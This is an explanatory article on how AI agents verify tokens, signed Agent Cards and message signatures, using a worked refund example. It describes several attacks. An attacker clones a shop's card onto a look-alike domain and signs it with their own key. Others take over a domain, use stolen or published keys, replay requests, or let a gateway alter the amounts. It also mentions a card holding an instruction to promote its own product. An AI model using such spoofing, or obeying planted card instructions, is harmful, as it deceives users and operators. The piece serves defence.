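# Credentials and identity between AI agents: what a receiver can and cannot learn by checking a credential itself

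## What does a receiver learn by checking a credential itself?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to call tools and send messages on behalf of a person or organisation. A traveller's agent might book a room by writing to a hotel's agent, with no human reading the messages. The hotel's agent has to decide whether to act on a request from a program it has never dealt with. The request usually comes with a credential, such as a token or certificate, which the sender offers as proof of identity or permission. A receiver can check much of a credential without asking anyone else, but it can easily infer too much from the result.

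This mattered less while agents stayed inside one company. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) points out that in early deployments a single operator ran the agents, managed their identities and enforced the rules, so in-house checks could be enough. (The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and expired in September 2026.) Issuers and policies differ between organisations, so a receiver cannot assume that a credential that counts in one organisation also counts in another.

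### How agents send each other requests

Agents commonly use two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a database or a payment system. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardises how one agent hands work to another. The same server often supports both. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the protocol joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

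An A2A exchange typically starts with the Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the agent's web domain. The card lists the agent's name, skills, network addresses and the authentication methods it accepts, and its owner can sign it. The calling agent reads the card and sends a Message. The other agent may answer at once or open a Task, which moves through states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected" and can yield an Artifact, the finished product. The caller sees the card, a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, memory or plans, and the receiver knows just as little about the caller.

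According to the A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, a guide from before version 1.0, an A2A message body contains no user or client identity. The sender gets its credential outside A2A and puts it in an HTTP header, a line of metadata sent with a web request. The receiving server must authenticate every request, and whoever builds that server decides what an authenticated sender may do. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes, but does not specify what the check should allow. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, stresses that an Agent Card is not an authorisation decision and that operators still have to validate credentials themselves.

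### A refund request and its token

Suppose a customer's agent asks a shop's payments agent for a $120 refund on order 81 and attaches a signed token. The payments agent is the receiver. The company that runs the customer's agent is the issuer, because it created and signed the token.

The signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically linked numbers. The issuer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign data, the issuer runs an algorithm that takes the data and the private key and produces the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the data. The test fails if even one character of the data has changed. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

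A passing test therefore establishes that whoever controls the private key signed this data, and that the data has not changed since (Suzuki and Abe, 2026, *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*). Even this slightly overstates the result, because the computation itself shows only that the signature fits the data under a given public key. The receiver has to learn from somewhere else that the key belongs to a particular company.

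The token in the example has the format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, standardised. It is one line of text in three parts with periods between them: a header that names the signing algorithm, a set of claims, and the signature. The text looks scrambled, but it is only an encoding that makes it safe to put in a web address, and anyone can decode it. Decoded, the claims are these:

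```
{
  "iss": "https://assistant.example",
  "sub": "agent-5512",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the assistant company. The subject (sub), the party the token is about, is the customer's agent. The audience (aud) is the receiver the issuer made the token for. The issue time (iat) and expiry time (exp) are given in seconds since the start of 1970, and correspond to 10:00 and 10:10 UTC on 1 December 2026.

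The token doesn't contain the order number, 81, or the amount, 120 dollars. Those details are in the message, and the signature covers only the token. If the customer's agent had asked for 1,200 dollars, or for a refund on somebody else's order, the token would be identical and its signature would still be valid.

### Checking the token, step by step

The token reaches the payments agent at 10:04. Local validation means the checks the receiver can make using only the token, its own clock and settings, and keys it already holds. They go roughly as follows.

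1. **Parse.** The receiver splits the text at the periods, decodes the parts and confirms that the header and claims are well-formed. Jones and colleagues demand care even here. If a claim name occurs twice, the software must either reject the token or keep only the last value. Otherwise two programs could read two different audiences out of one token.

2. **Check the algorithm.** The algorithm's name in the header comes from whoever made the token, so the receiver compares it with its own list of acceptable ones. This is more than a formality. The standard obliges every conforming library to support the value "none", which means no signature at all, for cases where something else protects the data. A receiver that went along with "none" in a refund request would be accepting claims that anyone could have typed. The only other algorithm that libraries must support is HS256, which uses one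 shared secret both to make the protective code and to check it. Between separate companies that is awkward, because anyone able to check such a token could also have forged it. The example uses ES256, a public-key algorithm that the standard recommends but does not require.

3. **Find the key.** The receiver looks up the public key that its settings list for `https://assistant.example`. Signed data often comes with its own verification key, or with a pointer to one, and using that key without further thought would defeat the exercise, since a forger can enclose a key as easily as a signature. Jones and colleagues warn that the key will typically need to be verifiably under the control of the party named as issuer.

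4. **Verify the signature.** This is pure arithmetic. Given the same token and the same key, every receiver gets the same answer.

5. **Compare issuer and audience.** The issuer must be one that the receiver accepts, and the audience must include the receiver's own name. The comparison is exact, down to capital letters. If the token has an audience claim and the receiver is not in it, the receiver must reject the token.

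6. **Compare the times.** 10:04 falls before 10:10, so the token is still good. The standard permits a little leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes, so in practice a token like this one might work until 10:12 or so.

The token passes, but one containing much less could pass too. Jones and colleagues set out a ten-step procedure for "validating" a token, but it covers only parsing and cryptography, as steps 1 to 4 above do. The rules for audience and expiry appear elsewhere in the standard, with the definitions of those claims, and apply only if the claims are present. All the standard claims are optional, so a correctly signed token with no claims would pass all ten steps. The standard leaves each application to decide which claims a token must contain, because that depends on the context. The developer of the payments agent therefore has to make it reject any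 token that lacks an issuer, an audience or an expiry time.

### What the receiver still does not know

Many things can go wrong if the payments agent checks the format, the signature and the expiry time and then stops. It still does not know:

- why this issuer's statements should count for anything;
- who is presenting the token;
- whether the issuer meant the token for this receiver or for some other one;
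- whether the issuer has withdrawn it since 10:00;
- whether it permits a refund, on this order and for this amount;
- whether what the message asserts is true, for instance that the goods never arrived.

One more local check can close some of these gaps, but no local check can close the rest. A local check uses only the token, the clock, the receiver's settings and its stored keys, so it must give the same answer in any two situations where those are identical. If what the receiver wants to know differs between two such situations, it can't find that out with a local check.

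Withdrawal is the clearest example of something a receiver cannot learn from the credential itself. Suppose the customer dismissed the agent at 10:02 and the issuer cancelled its token. At 10:04 the payments agent holds the same bytes it would hold if the customer were still happy with the agent, so checking them more carefully will not help. It needs information from outside the token, or a token lifetime so short that it can accept not knowing. The payments agent also cannot tell from the token whether the message is true, because the token is identical whether or not the parcel arrived. The shop may well have delivery records that settle the question, but those records are evidence about the parcel, and the credential adds nothing to them.

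The audience gap is easy to close. The receiver just has to compare its own name with the audience name in the token, so oversight is the only excuse for leaving this check out.

A receiver can check for itself who is presenting a token only if the issuer has tied the token to a key. A plain token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, and a thief's copy is identical to the original. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C's) standard for signed digital versions of things like diplomas and licences, states that its format does not by itself prevent replay or spoofing and includes no mechanism to establish that the presenter has the right to present the credential. To address this, the issuer can write the agent's public key into the token, and the agent can sign something fresh with the matching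 private key. The receiver can check that second signature locally and distinguish the agent from a thief who copied only the token.

Permission, too, can be checked only in part. If an issuer added a claim that allows refunds up to 200 dollars, the receiver could confirm by itself that a 120-dollar refund is within the limit. But it couldn't tell from the credential whether the customer ever gave the agent that authority, or whether the assistant company has any standing to grant rights over the shop's money.

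The remaining check is on the issuer, and the shop can compare `https://assistant.example` with its list without contacting anyone. But anyone can generate a pair of keys, write any issuer name into a token and sign it, and the signature will be valid under the forger's own public key. The shop can detect the forgery because it has already paired the real issuer's name with the real issuer's key. It could not have computed that pairing from tokens. Somebody at the shop obtained it earlier, through a contract, a visit to a website or a list kept by a third party, and the check is only as reliable as that outside information.

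### "Verified" and "validated"

Sporny and colleagues distinguish *verification* from *validation*. Verification is checking whether a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. The credential must conform to the format, its signature or other proof must be valid, and its status check, if it has one, must succeed. Validation is deciding whether the claims meet the verifier's own requirements for a particular use. Their standard defines how to verify a credential. They tell verifiers to validate the claims before relying on them, but leave the methods out of scope because they vary too widely. They also state that a credential can be verifiable without being true.

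Ten years earlier, Jones and colleagues had used "validating" for the parsing and signature steps, which is close to what the W3C calls verification. So if one engineer says a token has been "validated", meaning that the signature is correct, another may think the business has decided to accept it. Similarly, the general public tends to take "verified" to mean "true".

The W3C standard treats the status check as part of verification but the validity period as part of validation, because an expired credential can still serve some secondary purpose. An out-of-date driving licence, for example, still shows a date of birth. Local validation checks the signature, which belongs to verification, and the expiry time, which belongs to validation. It leaves out the status check, which generally means asking someone else.

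| Check | JWT standard | W3C credential standard | Suzuki and Abe | Can the receiver do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature fits | part of "validating" | verification | layer 1 | yes, with the key in hand |
| Not expired | separate rule, if the claim is present | validation | a fact that feeds layer 3 | yes |
| Not withdrawn | no rule | verification, if the credential has a status | a fact that feeds layer 3 | no, it needs fresh news |
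| Issuer acceptable | left to the application | validation | layer 3 | only with a list from outside |

### The view from the receiver's side

The layers in the table come from Suzuki and Abe's model. They argue that most discussion of credentials concentrates on the issuer (which format to use, under whose governance) and neglects what the verifier must have and what it must take on trust. Their model splits the verifier's work into three layers, each logically dependent on the one below. Layer 1 is signature verification, layer 2 is interpreting what the claims mean, and layer 3 is validation in the W3C's sense, the decision to accept.

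Suzuki and Abe illustrate the layers with a graduate who shows a digital diploma to an employer. At layer 1, the employer's software confirms that nobody has altered the diploma and that the holder of a certain key signed it. At layer 2, the software reads which institution awarded which degree to whom, using a vocabulary that universities and employers share. At layer 3, it applies the employer's rule, such as "accept only degrees from accredited institutions". The employer cannot get the list of accredited institutions from the diploma. Suzuki and Abe write that whether an issuer is acceptable "cannot be answered by the verifier alone".

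The same layers apply to the refund token. Layer 2 is harder than it looks because the token's subject, "agent-5512", could be a piece of software, one running copy of it, or one customer's account with the assistant company. The JWT standard requires only that the name be unique, either worldwide or among that issuer's names, and leaves its handling to the application. Unless the shop and the issuer have agreed on what the name stands for, the payments agent can verify the string but has little idea what it refers to.

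Suzuki and Abe add two kinds of supply, which cut across all three layers. Constitution is the set of arrangements a community shares, including which issuers it recognises and which keys it starts from. Logistics is how and when that material gets to the verifier. The employer can check the diploma offline because its software already has the starting key and the list, the graduate hands over the rest, and Suzuki and Abe assume that nobody revokes a degree. They contrast this with a driving licence, which an authority may suspend at any time. An agent's permission to ask for refunds is much more like the licence. If the shop's policy demands up-to-date status, sending more signed material with the token will not let the shop check it offline.

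They write the decision to accept as D(E, A, R, P). E is the computational evidence, which for the refund is the token, the key and the time. A is the set of assumptions the verifier has chosen to treat as true, for instance that this key belongs to the assistant company and that the company signs only what it means to sign. R is the rules of inference, and P is the verifier's policy. The same four inputs always give the same decision, which restates the two-situations test. The notation is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the shop pays a refund it should not have paid. If the software misread the expiry time, the mistake was in how it handled E. If the signature was valid but the assistant company had let an impostor register as agent-5512, every computation was correct and the mistake was a false assumption in A, perhaps one that nobody had written down.

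The split also applies when a shop leaves the checking to a gateway, a server that inspects requests before they reach the shop's agents. If the gateway passes on the token and the other signed material, the payments agent can repeat the checks, and all of it counts as evidence. If the gateway passes on only the word "valid", the agent is making an additional assumption, which may be reasonable, that the gateway did its job.

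Suzuki and Abe tested their model mainly on educational credentials, using cases they picked themselves, and they say they did not look for cases it fails to explain. The model is therefore better read as a careful vocabulary than as a tested theory, but one of its distinctions is hard to dispute: a verifier can delegate the arithmetic, the interpretation and even the running of its acceptance rules, but if it delegates the choice of starting assumptions, it is no longer the one accepting the credential. If a trade body published a list of approved agent issuers with `https://assistant.example` at the top, the shop's payments agent would have no more reason to honour the token than before until somebody at the shop decided to rely on that list.

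## What does a valid signature prove about who an agent is?

Before the customer's agent can ask for a refund, it has to find the shop's payments agent by reading an Agent Card. The card gives the address where the customer's agent will send its request and its token, so a thief could use a forged card to receive both. Here the customer's agent is the receiver, and the shop's signed card is the credential it has to judge.

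As with the refund token, a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. It leaves open:

- whether the key belongs to the party named on the card;
- whether that name belongs to the company the receiver has in mind;
- whether the company behaves honestly;
- whether the key is still in the right hands.

Signed cards use the general format for signed data set out in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015). Jones warns that unless the receiver's way of obtaining public keys authenticates where they came from, "it is unknown what party signed the message". According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, signatures let clients verify that a card comes from the claimed provider, but this is true only for a client that already knows which key is the provider's.

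Other identity schemes have the same limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes decentralised identifiers for agents, which are names tied to a key without a central registrar. The agent signs a fresh challenge to prove that it holds the key bound to its identifier. A card signature proves slightly less, because the shop may have signed the card months ago and anyone can copy the card. A perfect copy does little harm, since its address still leads to the real shop.

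### Checking a signed Agent Card

Section 8.4 of the A2A specification, version 1.0, contains the rules for signing. A card's "signatures" field is a list, and each entry holds a signature and a protected header, so called because the signature covers it. For the shop's card, the decoded header might be:

```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "key-1",
  "jku": "https://payments.shop.example/jwks.json"
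}
```

The header names the signing algorithm (alg) and the key (kid). The last line (jku) is the address of a key set, a file where the signer publishes its public keys. The client either fetches that file and picks out "key-1", or finds the key in its own store.

Next it has to reconstruct the bytes that the shop signed. JSON, the text format of the card, allows the same data to appear with different spacing and in a different order, and a signature made over one version would fail on another. Both sides therefore convert the card to a canonical form, following a standard called RFC 8785. They set the signatures field aside, because a signature cannot cover itself. They also drop some fields that hold only default values. Take this fragment:

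```
{ "name": "Shop Payments",
  "description": "",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "skills": [] }
```

Its canonical form is:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Shop Payments","skills":[]}
```

The spaces and the empty "extensions" list are gone, and the field names are in alphabetical order. The description and skills are also empty, but they stay because every card must have those fields, and "streaming" stays because the shop explicitly set it to false. The specification's list of verification steps includes removing properties with default values, but without these exceptions. A programmer who read only that line would remove too much, compute different bytes and reject a genuine card.

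Finally, the client joins the encoded header and the encoded canonical card with a period and checks the signature against the result. The signature covers both the endpoint address and the key set's address, so changing either one invalidates the signature.

Much of this is optional:

| Rule in the A2A specification | Status |
|---|---|
| The provider signs its card | optional |
| A signed card uses the canonical form | required |
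| The header names the algorithm and the key | required |
| The header gives the address of a key set | optional |
| The client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | recommended |
| The client fetches keys over a secure channel | recommended |
| The client keeps its own store of trusted keys | optional |
| The client refuses expired or revoked keys | required |

An unsigned card still conforms to the specification, according to a November 2026 reading of it in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). So an attacker who cannot forge a signature can try deleting it. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, verification is off by default, but once a developer turns it on, the client refuses any unsigned card, according to the toolkit's *Card Signing* documentation. The client also checks cards that come from a disk cache or a registry. The encrypted web connection (HTTPS) cannot protect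 those cards because it authenticates only the server that delivers them, whereas a signature travels with the card.

### A look-alike card that passes every step

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists "shadowing", the cloning of legitimate agents, as a risk of A2A. Ghumare describes the simplest case, a copy of a trusted card with only the endpoint address changed.

Suppose an attacker registers the domain `payments-shop.example`, with a hyphen where the real address has a period. The attacker copies the shop's card and changes the endpoint from `https://payments.shop.example/a2a` to `https://payments-shop.example/a2a`. This invalidates the old signature, so the attacker generates a new key pair, publishes the public key at `https://payments-shop.example/jwks.json`, puts that address in the header and signs the card. The attacker then only has to get the card to the customer's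 agent, perhaps through a search result or a poorly vetted catalogue.

The customer's agent puts the card in canonical form, fetches the key set over a properly encrypted connection, finds "key-1" and verifies the signature. Every check passes, which shows that nobody has altered the card since the attacker signed it.

The reasoning is circular, because the client trusts the key because it is listed in the card, and trusts the card because the key verifies its signature. Closer inspection would not help a client that knows nothing about the shop beforehand. Each card has a name, an endpoint, a key set and a matching signature, so checking the signatures cannot show which card is the original.

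None of the verification steps compares the addresses inside the card, and doing so wouldn't help much either. A client could require the endpoint and the key set to share a domain, but the attacker's do. It could also require the provider's website to match, but the attacker would edit that line before signing. That rule would reject legitimate cards too, including the specification's sample, which has its key set on `example.com`, its endpoints on `georoute-agent.example.com` and its provider's website at `www.examplegeoservices.com`.

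The attacker can even leave the shop's original signature in the list beside the new one. The original fails but the new one passes, which is enough for a client that requires only one valid signature. Jones leaves the choice of which signatures must pass to each application.

Ghumare concludes that a valid signature shows that a card has not been altered since it was signed, but does not establish whose card it is. The client must therefore decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. To do that, it needs a trust anchor, which is a key or issuer that it accepted before the card arrived and uses to accept others.

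### Pinned keys

The most direct anchor is the shop's own public key. If someone at the assistant company obtained it beforehand, the customer's agent can ignore the card's directions and test the signature with the stored key, which is called pinning. The look-alike fails this test because its author does not have the matching private key. In AG2's toolkit, the developer supplies a function that receives the key's name and the key set's address and returns a key. The simplest example pins a key in one line of code, using a function that ignores both inputs and always returns the same key.

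Pinning works only if the stored key was the right one to begin with. The client must also store whose key it is. If it kept fifty partners' keys together and accepted a card signed with any of them, it would accept a card that a florist on the list had signed in the shop's name. AG2 avoids this by letting the developer set a verifier for each card address.

For a dozen known partners, pinning is probably the best choice. It doesn't help with strangers, whose keys nobody has collected. Some software saves whatever key it sees at first contact and raises an alarm if the key later changes. That catches later substitutions, but if the look-alike arrived first, the software will have saved its key and will raise the alarm when the real shop connects.

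### Approved addresses, and what a domain shows

A client can also pin the address where a provider publishes its keys and fetch the current key from there. *JWT BCP* (Sheffer, 2026), a draft update of the Internet Engineering Task Force's advice on tokens, recommends checking key set addresses against a list of permitted locations. This is mainly meant to prevent a different attack, in which an attacker supplies an address that makes a server fetch something from inside its own network. But the same list also stops the look-alike, as long as the client accepts only keys from `payments.shop.example` for the shop's card.

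The client has to supply that pairing itself. For tokens, Sheffer requires the application to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. An Agent Card has no issuer claim. Its closest equivalent is an optional "provider" field, where anyone can write anything.

The client also has to compare the whole host name, or at least require a period before `shop.example`. If a programmer tries to allow every address on the shop's domain by testing only whether the host name ends in `shop.example`, the test will also accept `payments-shop.example`, which is a different domain.

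This method assumes that the shop controls its web server and domain name, and that nobody else can put files at the approved address. It also relies on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys. Jones requires the client to fetch the key set over an encrypted connection and to validate the server's identity, which is a domain name. For an ordinary web certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a certain file to appear on the site. The certificate shows that the applicant passed the check at the time, but not whether the applicant is the shop or someone else using the shop's name.

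Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe two ways to exploit this. An attacker can register a new domain and publish a malicious card there, which is cheap and requires no break-in, or take over a legitimate domain and replace its card. They consider the takeover more severe because the attacker inherits whatever trust others had placed in the organisation, including its place on approved lists.

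A takeover can also defeat the signature. If the card and the key set are on the same web server, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. A client that fetches its key from the approved address will then accept the intruder's card, but a client with a pinned key will refuse it. AG2 advises keeping the private key out of the program that serves the card, so that an intruder on the server cannot sign with it.

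Even a domain in its owner's hands is no evidence of good conduct. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid public cards. Two people labelled them independently and, after settling ten disagreements, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its product the top recommendation. An operator can publish such a card on its own domain with a perfectly good signature. (The labels concern the text of the cards. Nobody tested how the agents behaved.)

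### Certificate chains and build records

A client can rely on a trusted third party when dealing with companies it doesn't know. In the month that Google published A2A, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommended card signatures backed by a trusted certificate authority. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a related approach in which an authority signs the templates from which agents get their identities. That draft is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

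A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name. An intermediate authority might sign the shop's certificate, and a root authority might sign the intermediate authority's certificate. The client checks each signature in turn until it reaches a root it already holds. It needs that stored root because an attacker can set up a root authority on a laptop and issue a complete chain in which every signature is valid.

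The method works only if the client is right to trust the root in its store, every authority in the chain checked what it certified, and the client compares the certified name with the one it wanted. An ordinary web certificate for the look-alike `payments-shop.example` is genuine, so a client that checked only for a valid chain would accept it. Some authorities also check company registration, which ties the key to a legal entity, but a dishonest company can register too. JWS headers can carry a certificate chain, but the A2A specification mentions only the key's name and the key set's address, and AG2's key function receives only those two. A client therefore needs extra code to use chains.

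A card's signature can also identify the process that produced the card. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, works roughly like this. An automated build service runs the company's release procedure and vouches for which procedure it is running. A certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that names the code repository and the procedure. The build signs the card with a temporary key, then discards the key, and a public log records the signing. The client checks that the card came from, say, the shop's official repository.

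Without a long-lived private key, there is much less to steal. But the client must already know which repository belongs to the shop, and must trust the build service, the authority and the log. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can have it signed like any other release. The record also shows only how the card was made, and the server at the endpoint may be running different software.

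### Stolen keys and published keys

All of these methods assume that only the rightful owner can use the private key. Jones warns that a thief who obtains the key can pose as the owner. The thief's signatures will be just as valid. Companies often keep important keys in hardware that signs on request and never releases the key. That makes copying harder, but *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that proving possession of the key does not stop malicious code inside the legitimate program from using it. An attacker who controls the shop's agent can ask the hardware for signatures just as the agent does.

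An attacker can sometimes sign as an agent without stealing its private key, because the key is already public. Technical standards print complete key pairs, including the private key, so that programmers can test their software, and Jones's appendix contains one. A hurried developer could copy such a key into a live service. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation of a commercial website checker, describes a test for Agent Cards whose declared signing key matches one of these published examples. A signature made with such a key verifies, but anyone who has read the standard could have made it. A receiver can check for this locally by keeping a list of the published keys and refusing them.

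### Changing keys, and keys that break

Companies routinely replace their keys to limit the damage from a theft they may not have noticed. The A2A specification allows several signatures on one card for this purpose. During a changeover, the shop signs the card with both the old and new keys, so clients that know either one continue to work. Once the clients have the new key, the shop drops the old signature.

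A client that has pinned the shop's old key must not learn the new one from the card. The signatures field lies outside the signed content, so a signature made with the old key does not cover one made with the new key. Anyone who handles the card in transit could add their own signature without invalidating the shop's, and a client that stored every key it found on a valid card would also store an attacker's. The shop has to announce the new key separately, for instance in a message signed with the old key or at an approved address.

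Clients must not use expired or revoked keys, but a bare public key in the usual JSON format has no expiry date, so the client has to learn the key's status from a certificate, its own records or the provider. The card has no expiry field either. If the shop gave up a domain that an old card lists as its endpoint, somebody else could register the domain and circulate the card, which would verify for as long as clients accepted the key. Retiring the key invalidates every card it signed, including the good ones, so the shop must sign its current cards again with a new key.

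Finally, a public key contains enough information to work out the private key, so a signature is reliable only if that computation would take too long to be practical. For RSA, an older and still common signature method, the attacker has to factor a very large number. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits in September 2026 with the help of the company's Claude model, and that he said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets.

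The A2A specification gives two example algorithms, RS256 and ES256. RS256 uses RSA, and a companion to Jones's standard already requires its keys to be at least 2,048 bits long. Factoring, which can break short RSA keys, does not threaten ES256, because ES256 relies on a different mathematical problem. A client can determine an RSA key's length from the key itself, so it can refuse short keys without consulting anyone else.

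## Who is sending this message?

The customer's agent has found the shop's real card, and at 10:04 its request for a $120 refund reaches the payments agent. The token names "agent-5512", and its signature, audience and expiry time are in order. The shop still doesn't know who sent the request, partly because people use the word "sender" for at least five different things:

- the network endpoint, which is the machine at the other end of the connection;
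- the client application, a program that its maker has registered with the token's issuer;
- the running agent, one copy of that program working on one customer's task;
- the person or company the agent acts for;
- a name in the message text, such as "I'm writing on behalf of Peter Lund".

The assistant company might run a thousand agents on one machine, all copies of the same registered application, each working for a different customer. A shop that correctly identifies the machine still doesn't know which customer wants a refund.

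### What each kind of evidence identifies

In Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, normally only the server presents a certificate. The customer's agent learns that it has reached `payments.shop.example`, but the shop learns only the internet address the connection came from. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves during the opening exchange that it holds the matching private key.

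Many access tokens come from OAuth, a framework in which an issuer grants a registered application limited access, usually on behalf of a user. The token can name both the application and the user, but those names record only whom the issuer created the token for. The issuer may not even have verified the application's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes "public clients", such as apps on a user's own device, which do not authenticate themselves to the issuer.

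A signed Agent Card shows who vouches for an agent's description. It doesn't show who sent a request, because cards are public and anyone can attach a copy. A signed message is better evidence of the sender, since the signature covers parts of that specific request.

| What the shop receives | Endpoint | Client application | Running agent | Person or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS connection | internet address only | no | no | no |
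| Mutual TLS connection | yes | if it has its own certificate | if it has its own certificate | if the certificate names them |
| Bearer token | no | as the issuer recorded it | if the issuer names each agent | as the issuer recorded them |
| Signed Agent Card | no | no | no | only whoever vouches for the card |
| Signed message | no | if it has its own key | if it has its own key | if the shop knows whose key it is |
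| Name in the text | no | no | no | no |

### What a gateway hides

TLS protects a single connection between two machines. Many companies put a gateway in front of their agents, and the gateway usually ends the encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the agent behind it. If a shop's payments agent is behind such a gateway, the other end of its connection is always the gateway, no matter who sent the request to the shop.

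With mutual TLS, the gateway receives the client's certificate but the payments agent does not. The gateway can copy the certificate's details into an extra header. The payments agent then relies on the gateway to report those details correctly. It must also be sure that the request came through the gateway, because anyone who can reach the payments agent directly can send the same header.

The gateway also holds every token in readable form. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists such proxies among the places where tokens leak, along with malicious browser extensions and log files that record too much. A compromised gateway could also change the amount from $120 to $1,200 before passing the request on, and the token would still be valid because it doesn't include the amount.

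### Tying a token to a key with DPoP

The plain refund token is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it from a log can use it just as the customer's agent does. Careful handling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Fett and colleagues point to past leaks through flaws in other layers of software, such as the Heartbleed bug. They add that a client has to disclose its token to every server it uses the token with, and one of those servers may be dishonest.

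Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The standard by Fett and colleagues, known as DPoP, works as follows.

1. The customer's agent generates a key pair. When it asks the issuer for a token, it encloses a small signed statement, called a proof, which contains its public key.
2. The issuer checks the proof and writes a hash of the public key into the token. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one.)
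3. For every request to the shop, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The shop checks the token as before, then the proof, and refuses the request if either fails.

Decoded, the proof for the refund request might look like this, with the long values cut out:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { the agent's public key }
}
{
  "jti": "q3Zt81_LmXv0-RfA",
  "htm": "POST",
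  "htu": "https://payments.shop.example/a2a",
  "iat": 1796119440,
  "ath": "hash of the token"
}
```

The second part contains a unique identifier (jti), the type of web request (htm), the request's destination address (htu), the signing time of 10:04 (iat), and a hash of the token (ath).

The standard lists twelve checks on a proof. About half concern its form, such as whether there is only one proof and whether it uses a permitted public-key algorithm. The shop then checks that the signature verifies with the enclosed key, that the request type and address match the actual request, that the proof is recent, and that the token hash is correct. Finally, it checks that the enclosed key is the one the issuer tied the token to.

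Without that last comparison, the proof would be worthless, because a forger could enclose their own key and sign with it, as happened with the look-alike Agent Card. But the shop has already verified a token in which the issuer recorded the right key's hash, and the forger's key doesn't match that hash. The shop can do all these checks without contacting the issuer.

A thief who copied only the token can't use it, because making a proof requires the private key. A dishonest server that receives a request can't reuse it at the shop, because the proof contains that server's address. The token hash prevents a thief from using a proof with a different token that the same agent holds.

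### Replays, and proofs made in advance

The thief can still copy the whole request, including the proof, and send it to the same address again. If the shop's refund software doesn't check whether it has already refunded order 81, the customer gets $240.

Fett and colleagues require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time after its creation, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can also store each proof's identifier for that period and refuse any it has already received. It needs this record because a copied proof is identical to the original, so checking the credential itself can't reveal which came first. The server can keep the record without outside help, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always feasible when several servers share one address and do not share their records, because the copy might arrive at a server that never received the original.

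Anyone who controls the client can also sign proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on the bank's computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's controls. A valid proof then shows only that the sender has a proof. The server can guard against this by sending the client a nonce, an unpredictable value, and requiring it in later proofs. Because the nonce is unpredictable, nobody can sign a proof containing it before the server issues it. This sometimes requires an extra round trip, when the server rejects a request and supplies a new nonce.

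The receiver can also fail to enforce this protection. A server that accepts both DPoP and bearer tokens must reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof. An older server that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the hash of the key in the token and accept the token from anyone.

A DPoP proof does not cover the message body, so a compromised gateway can change the amount and all twelve checks will still pass. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and rely on TLS to protect it. That works when TLS runs all the way from the customer's agent to the payments agent, but not when a gateway in between decrypts the messages.

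### Signing the message itself

Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, standardised a way to sign chosen parts of a web request. They designed it for cases where intermediaries may transform the message on its way. The sender writes out the chosen parts in a fixed form, adds some details about the signature, and signs the resulting text. For the refund it might be:

```
"@method": POST
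"@authority": payments.shop.example
"@path": /a2a
"authorization": the token
"content-digest": hash of the message body
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
   "authorization" "content-digest");created=1796119440;
   expires=1796119500;keyid="agent-5512-key";nonce="b81Xw0..."
```

(The last entry is a single line in practice.) The signature does not directly cover the body, so the sender puts a hash of the body into a header and signs that header. The shop then goes through these steps:

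1. It confirms that the signature covers everything the shop cares about. A perfectly valid signature over only the method and the host name would leave the amount unprotected.
2. It finds the public key for "agent-5512-key" in a source it trusts, such as its own records or the token.
3. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
4. It hashes the body and compares the result with the signed hash. If a programmer forgets this step, an altered amount gets through with a valid signature.
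5. It checks the time. This signature is good from 10:04 to 10:05.
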